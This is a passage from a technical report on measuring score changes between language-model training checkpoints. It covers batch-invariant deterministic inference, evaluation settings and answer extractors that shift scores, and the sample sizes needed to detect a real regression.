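Thinking Machines Lab's solution is to fix the order of addition with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a GPU program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and a batch-invariant kernel adds the terms of each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. It might always divide 1,000 terms into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel varies the split with the workload. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, generation time rose from 26 to 42 seconds.

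Inference engines, the programs that run language models, have since adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode slows SGLang by 34% on average. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs with ordinary settings and one in deterministic mode. The *Batch Invariance* documentation for vLLM, another widely used engine, still labels the feature as beta. It lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and the models tested include DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

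Teams should check that the setting works on their own model. In a short student report, *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found that none of the small models they tried were batch-invariant under vLLM's first implementation. A quick check can also miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested one small model without any special kernels and found that batch size had no effect on sequences of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at more than half of the steps.

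Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same answers on a different type of GPU or a different software version. If a team tests step 400 on one kind of machine and step 450 on another, the change of machine can still affect which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

### Why a repeatable score can mislead

With greedy decoding in FP32, the 7B reasoning model scored 43.3% on AIME'24 every time. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question at temperature 0.7, it averaged about 54%, or about 11 points higher.

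Much of that gap probably comes from the temperature itself, since greedy scores in BF16 on the same A100 GPUs also averaged only 45.6%. But those six BF16 scores ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%, although only the batch size and number of GPUs changed. With FP32, the model settles each near-tie between tokens the same way every time, but the resulting chain of reasoning is still only one of many that it was almost equally likely to write.

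This is a problem for comparing checkpoints because deterministic inference repeats an answer only if the weights are identical. Fifty training updates also shift the logits, probably by more than rounding does, so near-ties will flip between step 400 and step 450 even if the model's ability has not changed.

Du and colleagues' comparison of number formats provides the closest evidence for the size of this effect. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K questions in both BF16 and FP16. It answered 9 questions correctly only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so 19 results changed while the number of correct answers went from 27 to 28. If two equally able checkpoints differed on 19% of questions, with each difference equally likely to favor either one, the gap between their scores on 30 questions would have a standard deviation of √(0.19/30), or 8 percentage points, so a two-question drop (6.7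 points) would be unremarkable.

The effect can be much smaller. Only 2% of results changed for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 66%, and the same calculation gives 2.6 points. Reasoning models are probably closer to the higher figure on hard questions, given how much their greedy scores varied in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

Rerunning a deterministic greedy test produces the same 30 answers, so the team can't average the noise away. Because the score never changes between runs, they may conclude that there is no noise.

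Repeatability does not require greedy decoding, however. In their deterministic modes, SGLang and vLLM can reproduce sampled answers from a fixed seed, so a team can sample 32 different answers per question and get exactly the same avg@32 when it repeats the test. That score still has the usual sampling error of an avg@32, about a point on AIME, but the team can estimate the error from the variation among the answers.

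### What determinism is good for

The best argument for deterministic inference is that it makes faults easier to find. If an unchanged checkpoint scores one question lower on the same machine, the team knows something in the software, the questions or the settings has changed. With ordinary inference, nobody would investigate a one-question difference. LMSYS recommends SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

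It also helps with audits. Someone reviewing a decision to pause or continue a run can regenerate the answers behind it and confirm that the recorded scores are genuine. As Du and colleagues point out, this check can fail if the auditor's machine uses a different number format, so the team should record the format, hardware and software version with each score.

Determinism can also help with training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In a Thinking Machines Lab experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the reward collapsed partway through training when the researchers ignored this mismatch. Making the two programs agree exactly prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction for the mismatch.

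LMSYS made the whole training process repeatable, and two separate runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. With this setup, a team could restart from an earlier checkpoint, reproduce a failure and change one thing at a time to find the cause.

For routine comparisons, compute is better used to sample more answers than to make inference deterministic. At SGLang's reported slowdown, turning determinism off would let a team sample about a third more answers per question with the same compute, which reduces the standard error from sampling by 14%. The team can turn determinism back on when it needs to explain a particular score.

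## Which evaluation settings shift scores, and what does a standardized harness fix?

Sampling more answers per question reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of an evaluation setting. Suppose a team tests the checkpoint from step 400 at a temperature of 0.6 and the one from step 450 at 1.0, with 64 answers per AIME question. The standard error of each score is under a point, but the gap between the scores still combines the change in the model with the effect of temperature.

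The difference between two checkpoints' scores has three parts:

measured difference = change in ability + (shift for the new checkpoint − shift for the old one) + noise

A shift is the amount by which a group of settings raises or lowers a checkpoint's average score, relative to some reference settings. Sampling more answers reduces noise but not the shift. The main reason to standardize is that shifts cancel in the difference between two checkpoints' scores if the same settings affect both equally. If training has changed how the model responds to a setting, some of the shift remains in that difference.

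### How far each setting moves a score

Hochlehnert and colleagues varied one setting at a time on nine models. They raised the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 with top-p at 0.9, then raised top-p from 0 to 1 with the temperature at 0.8. They also ran the same models on five computing clusters and compared two evaluation harnesses. Zhu and colleagues used the developers' recommended sampling settings, generated 64 answers per question, and varied details that test reports often leave out.

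Both groups emphasize the largest shifts they found, but the largest of many noisy differences is big even when a setting has no effect. The last column of the table therefore estimates the largest gap sampling noise alone would typically produce in each experiment. The estimates for temperature, top-p and clusters assume ten runs per result and 5.4 points of noise per AIME run. The other estimates use the halved-variance formula.

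| Setting | Measured by | Largest shift (points) | Typical largest gap from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 0 to 1 | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 15 | 7 |
| Top-p, 0 to 1 | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 8 | 7 |
| Computing cluster | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 8 | 4 to 5 |
| Harness | Hochlehnert and colleagues | 4.5 | 5 |
| Version of the AIME questions | Zhu and colleagues | 3.9 | 2 |
| Option order and answer position, GPQA Diamond | Zhu and colleagues | mostly above 5 | 1 |
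| Instruction before or after the question | Zhu and colleagues | under 2 | 2 |
| One GPU or two | Zhu and colleagues | under 2 | 2 |

The temperature effect is clearly real. Scores tended to peak at higher temperatures, which fits the gap of about 11 points between greedy and sampled scores for Yuan and colleagues' 7B model. The top-p figure is hardly larger than noise would produce. Scores generally rose with top-p on all three benchmarks, so top-p probably has some effect, but 8 points overstates it.

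Across compute clusters, Open-RS, a 1.5B model, varied by up to 8 points on AIME'24, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by up to 6. The 6-point difference could easily be chance, but the 8-point one probably isn't. Different hardware mostly changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that effect should average out like a change of seed, so a lasting difference between clusters would more likely come from something else, such as a library version.

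Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the differences between harnesses as generally small, at 1 to 2 points, but their results for two models fall outside that range. On AIME'24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 26.6% with both lighteval and evalchemy, two open-source harnesses, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. Each score averages only three runs, so the 4.5-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points. The experiment is too small to show whether the choice of harness matters.

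The strongest evidence of a shift comes from GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of four-option questions. Some open-source frameworks always list the correct answer as option A. Zhu and colleagues used this setting as their baseline, then moved the correct answer to B, C or D, changed the order of the option letters, or placed the answer at random. Most of these changes moved scores by more than 5 points, and models scored highest when the answer was always option A. The researchers suggest that shuffling makes a model's choices less stable. A simpler explanation is that the models are biased toward the first option, so always putting the answer there inflates their scores. With the answer at A, the four DeepSeek models scored 2 to 7 points above DeepSeek's own published results.

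Even the text of a question can differ between copies of a benchmark. Some AIME problems come with a diagram, which a text-only model has to read as drawing code. Some public copies include the code for every diagram, some only where the solution needs it, and some not at all. In most cases models scored higher with the full code. Answer keys can also change. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) rescored the stored predictions of two systems that extract relations between names in documents. On one measure, the first system led by 0.031 with the original answer key and trailed by 0.005 with a corrected one. The second difference is indistinguishable from zero, so the correction removed the first system's lead.

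Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that lowering the limit on response length reduced accuracy, particularly on problems that need long solutions. Removing the chat template, the fixed text and markers placed around a question to match the format used in training, lowered scores too, most of all for instruction-tuned models. Some base models, which have had no instruction tuning, may do better without a template.

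### Memory and time limits for agents

An agent's score depends partly on the machine used for the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports tests of a Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. Anthropic's engineers kept the model, harness and tasks fixed and varied only how strictly the system enforced those limits, in six steps. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement.

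Under strict enforcement of resource limits, 5.8% of tasks failed with infrastructure errors, often because the system killed a program during a brief peak in memory use. Allowing three times the specified resources cut these errors to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate, because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Raising the limits further increased the success rate by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6. The benchmark had become easier because the agent could now finish solutions that needed large libraries or heavy test suites.

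The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software. Over 227 problems with ten attempts at each, the score rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory. The engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though they did not measure this.

Random variation adds to these shifts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) analyzes 60,000 attempts by three models and two agent programs at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked problems. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. The halved-variance formula gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points for 500 tasks at a 50% success rate, so it seems to fit coding agents reasonably well too.

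Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test set-ups match. The same caution applies within a training run, because moving agent tests to a busier cluster between two checkpoints could cause a drop of that size even if the model hadn't changed.

### Why identical settings can still mislead

Training changes both how a model writes and how well it reasons. A setting that suited the checkpoint at step 400 can therefore put the one at step 450 at a disadvantage, even though the harness is unchanged.

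Response length is the most common example. Reinforcement learning often lengthens chains of reasoning. If more responses reach a 16,000-token limit at step 450 than at an earlier checkpoint, more of them end without an answer and count as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that responses close to their limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always incorrect.

The style of the answer can also change. If the model starts writing "so the total is 204" instead of putting 204 in a box, an extractor that looks only for boxes will miss the answer. Chang and colleagues' model had the opposite problem and kept using the box after they asked for hash marks.

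It is less obvious how to set the temperature. Reinforcement learning tends to sharpen a model's output distribution, making likely tokens even more likely. Halving the temperature has the same effect, and in the earlier example it turned 80% and 20% into 94% and 6%. If training from step 400 to step 450 only sharpened every choice by that much, step 450 at temperature 1 would behave exactly like step 400 at 0.5. Any difference between their scores at the same temperature would be a temperature effect, and the best temperature for step 450 would be twice the best one for step 400.

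This bias can favor either checkpoint. If unlikely tokens were causing mistakes at step 400, the sharper checkpoint will seem to have improved. If the temperature was already best for step 400, the sharper checkpoint may seem to have got worse.

Resource limits cause the same problem for agents. Anthropic describes a statistics task where some models start by installing many large Python libraries, which exhausts a strict memory limit before they write any code. Others implement the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A checkpoint that has learned to install the libraries would fail this task under a limit that did not affect its predecessor.

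### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a team collects 1,000 answers from each checkpoint. At step 450, the score has fallen from 54.0% to 48.6%. The table shows three possible causes.

| Outcome of each answer | Step 400 | Step 450, format lost | Step 450, responses longer | Step 450, reasoning worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the token limit | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Finished, but no readable answer | 50 | 140 | 50 | 50 |
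| Readable and correct | 540 | 486 | 486 | 486 |
| Readable and wrong | 360 | 324 | 314 | 414 |
| Score | 54.0% | 48.6% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Correct share of readable answers | 60% | 60% | 61% | 54% |

A team that records only the score can't distinguish these cases. The counts in the first two rows point to the likely cause, which the team can then test.

For the format case, it can rescore the stored responses, without new sampling, using an extractor that accepts answers in other forms. If the unreadable answers are correct 60% of the time, like the readable ones, both checkpoints score 57.0% and the apparent loss of reasoning ability disappears. In the other two cases, most of the gap remains after rescoring.

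Measuring the effect of truncation requires some new sampling. The team can raise the limit and let the responses that reached it continue from where they stopped. If 54% of them end in a correct answer, both checkpoints score 56.7%. If fewer do, part of the drop is real. A response that repeats the same lines forever will not recover at any limit, and that fault is worth pausing for.

The team has to apply each test to both checkpoints. Step 400 also has 50 unreadable and 50 unfinished answers, so recovering answers only at step 450 would make the newer checkpoint look better than it is.

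Comparing only the readable answers, which score 60% at step 400 and 61% in the truncation case, can hide a real loss. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong even when they finished. A token limit therefore removes answers that were less likely to be correct, so the score on the remaining answers makes the model look better than it is. A checkpoint with longer responses and weaker reasoning could still get 60% of its readable answers right.

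The score drop still matters to users who need the format or have the same token limit, but the team can use the diagnosis to decide whether to adjust the length penalty, the format reward or the training data.

### How much can an answer extractor change a comparison?

In one study of released models, the extractor accounted for most of the apparent gain. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, collected answers from base models and from versions of them trained with reinforcement learning, then scored the same stored text with several extractors. Some came from public evaluation code. Lyu also wrote a "fixed" extractor that accepts an answer either in a box or stated in the text. The difference between the two results is the format gain:

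format gain = improvement according to the public extractor − improvement according to the fixed extractor

On 500 multiple-choice science questions, the base model Qwen2.5-7B tended to end with a sentence such as "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version put the letter B in a box. The measured improvement was 30.6 points with an extractor that looks only for boxes, 9.8 with the fixed extractor, and 1.0 with a third that also accepts letters in the text. The third extractor found some base-model answers that the fixed one had missed, so even 9.8 is probably too high. A fourth extractor, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", showed a loss of 1.8 points, but neither prompt specified that format.

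Lyu pooled results for four pairs of 7B models on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. The average improvement was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor, so 82% of the gain was format gain. That share was 77% when language models read the responses in place of the fixed extractor, and it was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

These results don't apply everywhere. For a pair of 32B models with a different training recipe, only about 2% of the gain came from format, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. The format gain was also close to zero on free-form mathematics when the extractor looked for the last box, since both models boxed nearly every answer they gave. A team that tests two late checkpoints on AIME with a boxed-answer prompt is therefore fairly safe. The risk is greater early in training, when the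 model is still learning the format, and on benchmarks whose answer format differs from that of the training tasks.

A lenient extractor can also fail. In a trial with a Llama model, training moved answers away from the places where Lyu's fixed extractor searches, and the measured score fell 19 points. A team with a pause rule would have stopped that run. Lyu excluded the result from the pooled figure because the extractor could read too few of the answers, or could read far more from one model than from the other. The same check would help when comparing checkpoints. If the share of readable answers changes a lot between two tests, the scores aren't comparable until someone has read a sample of the responses.

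### Should a team tune the settings for each checkpoint?

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model and keeping them fixed across tasks. Giving every model the same settings, as the simplest standardized test would, may favour whichever model those settings happen to suit.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to always score outputs the same way, but to decide how far to standardize prompts and sampling settings based on the purpose of the test. For example, measuring the most a model can do may require a different prompt for each model.

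For routine monitoring of a training run, fixed settings are better. Tuning adds its own error, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose temperature had no effect and a team tried 11 temperatures on AIME. The best average would be about 2.7 points too high with ten runs at each temperature, and about 8.6 points too high with one. If the team tunes the new checkpoint and compares it with an old score from fixed settings, this error alone could hide a regression. Tuning both checkpoints equally makes the errors roughly cancel, but takes 11 times the compute.

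Even with fixed settings, the best temperature can change during the run. A sensible compromise is to keep the settings fixed and, if the score drops, test both checkpoints at two or three temperatures. If step 450 is worse at all of them, sharpening is an unlikely explanation. If it's worse only at the usual temperature, the team should hesitate before rolling back.

Tuning makes more sense when a team is choosing a checkpoint to release, because it can also choose the temperature that users will get. The team should then sample new answers at the chosen settings, so that the final score doesn't include the luck that helped those settings score highest.

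### What a standardized harness contains

There is no single standard for evaluation settings. In published tests listed by Hochlehnert and colleagues, sampling settings ranged from greedy decoding with a limit of 3,000 tokens to a temperature of 0.6 with a limit of 32,768, and the number of answers per question ranged from 1 to 64. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, open for comment until 31 March 2026, and noted that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. NIST covers the statistical side in a separate report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

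Most of the recommendations overlap, however, and a team can apply them to its own checkpoints:

- Software and hardware. The team saves the whole software environment as a container, a package that runs the same way on any suitable machine, and uses one type and number of GPUs. Hochlehnert and colleagues released such a container, with instructions for running it on rented A100 GPUs. For agents, Anthropic recommends specifying both the memory that each task is guaranteed and a higher level at which the system kills it. Scores at the two levels should differ by no more than noise.
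- Questions and answer key. The harness uses one saved copy, including any diagrams. For multiple choice, the position of the correct answer should vary between questions but stay the same for every checkpoint.
- Prompts. The saved prompt has to include text that the harness adds automatically. In Lyu's tests, the default system message for one model already asked for a boxed answer, so even the prompt without a format request contained one. Replacing that message cut the format share of the gain from over 85% to 31% for one pair of models on one benchmark.
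- Decoding settings. These are the temperature, top-p, the number of answers per question and the method of choosing seeds. As Zhu and colleagues' repeated runs showed, a harness that reuses one seed may produce copies.
- Token limit. It should be high enough that few responses reach it at any stage of training, and the harness should record how many do.
- Answer extractor. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend one that recognizes equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, instead of requiring an exact match. The harness should record the share of readable answers, and a second extractor should score the same responses.
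- Baseline. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to rerun the baseline model under identical conditions instead of citing its published score. During training, the team should retest the older checkpoint with the same script whenever anything in the harness changes.
- Outputs. Storing every response lets the team rescore old checkpoints after it fixes an extractor or corrects an answer key. Publishing the responses lets outsiders do the same.

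The list goes beyond what most test reports include, but everything on it except the rerun baseline takes little compute. Storing the outputs is probably the most useful item for a team that monitors checkpoints, because the team can't investigate a drop in scores without them.

A shared harness also makes results from different developers comparable. The software in *MathArena* (2025), for example, collects problems from new mathematics competitions, samples solutions, extracts the final answers and checks them. *MathArena* tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions in 2025. Using new problems addresses another source of error, since a model may have seen an older benchmark during training.

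### What remained of published gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. They used their own standardized setup, with tuned sampling settings and ten runs per model on AIME and AMC. The table shows average scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and four models trained from it.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC'23 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
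|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 | 30.5 | 52.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 69.2 | 84.2 | 28.6 | 51.8 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 31.7 | 54.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 | 30.8 | 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 31.0 | 55.5 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. In the new tests, none of these models was significantly better than the original model. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most variants trained with reinforcement learning show no meaningful improvement, and only DeepScaleR improved robustly and significantly across benchmarks.

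They seem too harsh on FastCuRL. They call its improvements modest and say they did not carry over significantly to AIME'25, which they take as a sign of overfitting. But FastCuRL scored 4.7 points above the original model on AIME'25, more than twice the standard error of that difference, and it matched or beat DeepScaleR on three of the six benchmarks. The data support the somewhat weaker conclusion that two of the models clearly improved, the Open-RS models did not, and several others are too close to call.

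Reinforcement learning looked more effective when it started from a base model. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 64.6% to 77.9% on MATH500 with one training recipe and to 83.9% with another. But some gains of this kind may come from format. Lyu describes an essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), who examined seven reinforcement learning papers and found that most gave their base models lower scores than the official ones, partly because of answer format and extraction. Lyu also cites an experiment by Shao and colleagues (2025) in which rewarding a model merely for producing a boxed answer raised its MATH500 score by 13.8 points, about half the improvement from rewarding correct answers.

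Longer training can still improve reasoning itself. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks two scores during training, a strict one that requires the trained format and a lenient one that doesn't. In short runs, most of the improvement was in format. When training continued for another 2,000 steps from an apparent plateau, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting can't easily explain. By then, 98.3% of responses used the required tags, and the strict score was also 40.8%.

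## How many questions and samples does it take to detect a real drop?

Once the settings are fixed, a team has to decide how many questions to use and how many answers to sample for each. The best choice depends on the relative sizes of the prediction noise and the data noise.

### Averaging answers removes only one kind of noise

If pᵢ is again the checkpoint's chance of solving question i, the law of total variance splits the variance of a single right-or-wrong result into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the sampling of answers:

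total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Miller bases his error bars on this equation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first term data variance and the second prediction variance, and applies the method to more than 100,000 pairs of models. With D for the data variance, P for the prediction variance, N questions and K independent answers to each,

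standard error of the score = √((D + P/K) / N)

Only P is divided by K, so sampling more answers per question does not reduce D's contribution to the error. The invented checkpoint from the start of this report, which always solves ten questions, solves ten half the time and never solves the other ten, has D = 0.167 and P = 0.083. If its score is used to measure its skill at problems of this kind, the standard error is 9.1 points with one answer per question, 7.6 with ten and 7.5 with 64. With one answer to each of 60 such questions, the standard error would be 6.5 points, so 60 answers to 60 questions measure skill more precisely than 1,920 answers to 30.

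Miller gives a similar example in which the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second answer per question cuts the total variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. He also warns against pooling all the answers as if each came from a separate question. For the invented checkpoint, pooling the 1,920 answers this way would give a standard error of 1.1 points, but the true standard error for its skill is 7.5 points.

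Lowering the temperature doesn't help either. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with pᵢ spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so every pᵢ becomes 0 or 1. Prediction variance falls to zero, but data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. A team that lowers the temperature to get steadier scores may therefore be replacing prediction noise, which it could reduce by averaging more samples per question, with data noise that extra samples don't reduce.

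### Comparing question by question

If A and B are the two checkpoints' results on a random question, a paired comparison averages the differences A − B, and the variance of one difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The variance of the difference between checkpoint A's and checkpoint B's scores is the average of (A's deviation from its mean − B's deviation from its mean)². Expanding the square and averaging each term gives the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The covariance is positive when both checkpoints tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

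Because the two models sample their answers independently, the covariance comes entirely from shared difficulty. Pairing can therefore cancel data noise but not prediction noise:

standard error of the difference = √((D_diff + P_A/K + P_B/K) / N)

D_diff is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two checkpoints' chances of success. If training has not changed any of those chances, D_diff is zero. For two copies of the invented checkpoint, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 12.9 points to 7.5 with one answer per question, and from 10.8 to 2.4 with ten. The standard error falls most when pairing is combined with averaging over several answers per question.

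Checkpoints of one run should gain a lot from pairing because they share almost all of their training. Wang found that even separately developed models with similar scores tend to do well and badly on the same questions. For such models on MATH500, the data part of the paired standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. On SWE-bench Verified, for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, it was about one sixth of the prediction part. Two checkpoints 50 steps apart in a single run are probably even more alike, though Wang did not measure such pairs.

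Wang works out the effect for typical pairs of language models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at a score of 50%:

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

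The third row illustrates a shortcut. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference is about √(p(1 − p)/N), the same as the standard error of one score. Wang found that this approximation holds for most benchmarks he examined. It underestimates the noise on multiple-choice tests when the models are close to guessing.

The two SWE-bench runs show the gain on real training curves. Run B scored above run A at every step, but when Wang resampled the 500 tasks without pairing the results, A came out ahead in many resamples. Pairing gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the usual 95% threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised z to 3.5. The formula predicts about 3.6 with data error at one sixth of prediction error.

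Averaging scores over consecutive checkpoints uses tests the team has already run. But the average describes a stretch of training rather than a single checkpoint, so a sudden drop takes several evaluations to show fully.

### What it costs to detect a drop

When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models, DeepScaleR averaged 37.0% on AIME'24 and the original model averaged 28.7%, with standard deviations between runs of 6.6 and 4.8 points. Suppose a checkpoint instead fell from 37.0% to 28.7% during training.

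With one run of each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is √(4.8² + 6.6²), or 8.2 points. The drop of 8.3 points gives a z of about 1, and the worse checkpoint would score higher about 15% of the time. A team that required 95% significance would detect the drop in only about one comparison in six. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to 2.6 points and z rises to 3.2, so the team would detect the drop about 90% of the time.

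These figures include only prediction noise. They support Hochlehnert and colleagues' conclusion that DeepScaleR's gain is significant, but only for these 30 questions.

The same calculation gives the smallest drop that a team can detect on 30 questions. If scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points per run and each checkpoint is run K times, an observed drop is significant at the 95% level when it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × 4.8/√K points. A real drop of that size would reach significance only half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the observed drop as to enlarge it. To be detected 80% of the time, the real drop has to be about 2.8 × √2 × 4.8/√K points.

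The last column of the table is based on Li and colleagues' finding that three Qwen3 models with 1.7B to 8B parameters averaged about 18,000 tokens per answer in thinking mode on competition problems.

| Answers per question | Drop that reaches significance (points) | Drop detected 80% of the time (points) | Tokens per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 19 | 0.5 million |
| 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.4 million |
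| 64 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 35 million |

Halving the detectable drop takes four times as many answers. To detect a one-point drop 80% of the time, a team would need about 360 answers per question and 195 million tokens per checkpoint, even if it ignored data noise.

A test with 64 answers to each of 30 questions uses 1,920 answers, nearly as many as four training steps in the DeepSeek recipe described earlier, which uses 512 per step. If the team tests every 50 steps and the answers are of similar length, testing adds about 7.5% to the number of tokens it generates. That is practical for one small benchmark, but perhaps not for ten benchmarks or for agent tasks that each take an hour.

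### Does data noise matter if both checkpoints answer the same questions?

Researchers disagree about whether prediction noise alone is enough to judge a difference. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using the standard deviation across seeds, which measures only prediction noise. Terminal-Bench also bases its confidence intervals on prediction noise, which Wang calls incorrect.

The argument for ignoring data noise is that both checkpoints took the same test, so if 64 answers per question show that step 450 solves fewer of these problems than step 400, the drop on these problems is real. For some purposes, only the questions on the test matter. Wang's examples are a driving test with published questions and a set of important unsolved problems.

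But most benchmarks are meant to measure a broader ability. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, each getting a random subset right. One scores 50 and the other 52. Repeating the test will always give the same two scores, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

Every point on a training curve comes from the same questions, so the jumps between evaluations show prediction noise but not data noise. Wang considers the curve a valid way to judge noise only when prediction noise is larger than data noise.

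The number of questions and samples needed depends on whether the claim is about this test or about ability in general, as it does for a single score. A decision to pause usually rests on a claim about ability, which has to allow for both kinds of noise. Still, a well-measured drop on the test alone is a good reason to look at the responses.

The distinction makes little difference when a test has few answers per question. In Wang's SWE-bench runs, the data error is one sixth of the prediction error for a single answer. At that ratio, including the data error raises the threshold on 30 questions from 13.3 to 13.5 points with one answer per question, from 4.2 to 4.8 with ten, and from 1.7 to 2.8 with 64. No number of answers brings the threshold below 2.2 points. The two errors are equal at about 36 answers per question, and beyond that the team should add questions rather than answers.

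Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a drop of size δ:

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × (D_diff + P_A/K + P_B/K) / δ²

For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. The next table applies the formula with the AIME'24 noise level of 4.8 points per run and the one-sixth ratio. That ratio comes from software tasks and may not carry over exactly to mathematics.

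| Answers per question | Questions to detect 5 points | Questions to detect 2 points | Total answers per checkpoint for 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| 4 | 120 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 16 | 39 | 245 | 3,900 |
| 64 | 19 | 118 | 7,500 |

Sampling one answer to each of many questions uses the least compute. But good questions are scarce, and sampling four answers per question instead of one cuts the number of questions needed by almost three quarters, while the total number of answers rises by only about 8%. Four to 16 answers per question is therefore a sensible range when the team can find a few hundred suitable problems. With only 30 problems, the only option is to sample more answers to each.

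In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. But the example's assumptions give a paired variance of 1/12, not the printed 1/9, so the answer should be about 727. Either way, the number needed depends heavily on how similar the two models are, as the table shows.

A second benchmark also reduces data noise. DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points on AIME'24 and 8.0 on AIME'25, which has 30 different questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues' table doesn't include the question-level results needed to calculate D_diff, so it has to be estimated. If question difficulty is U-shaped, as assumed earlier, and the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.9, including data noise lowers the z-scores from 3.2 and 3.8 to about 2.2 and 2.4. Wang suggests combining benchmarks by adding their z-scores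 and dividing by the square root of the number of benchmarks. That gives 3.3, so the gain probably extends beyond these particular problems.

With enough answers, even a consistent difference of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant, so the team also needs to decide how large a drop would matter. And an average measures only pass@1. In an example of Wang's, one model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves every question 10% of the time. The first averages 50% and the second 10%, but if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, the second will eventually solve every question with repeated attempts. Reinforcement learning can push a model towards the first pattern, and avg@k, however precise, would show that loss of variety as an improvement.

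### Confidence intervals on small benchmarks

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Thirty results may be too few for this to hold. *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, cites Bowyer and colleagues (2025) as objecting that such intervals are often too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The intervals can also be nonsensical. A score of 29 out of 30 gives an interval from 90% to 103%, and 30 out of 30 gives an interval of zero width at 100%.

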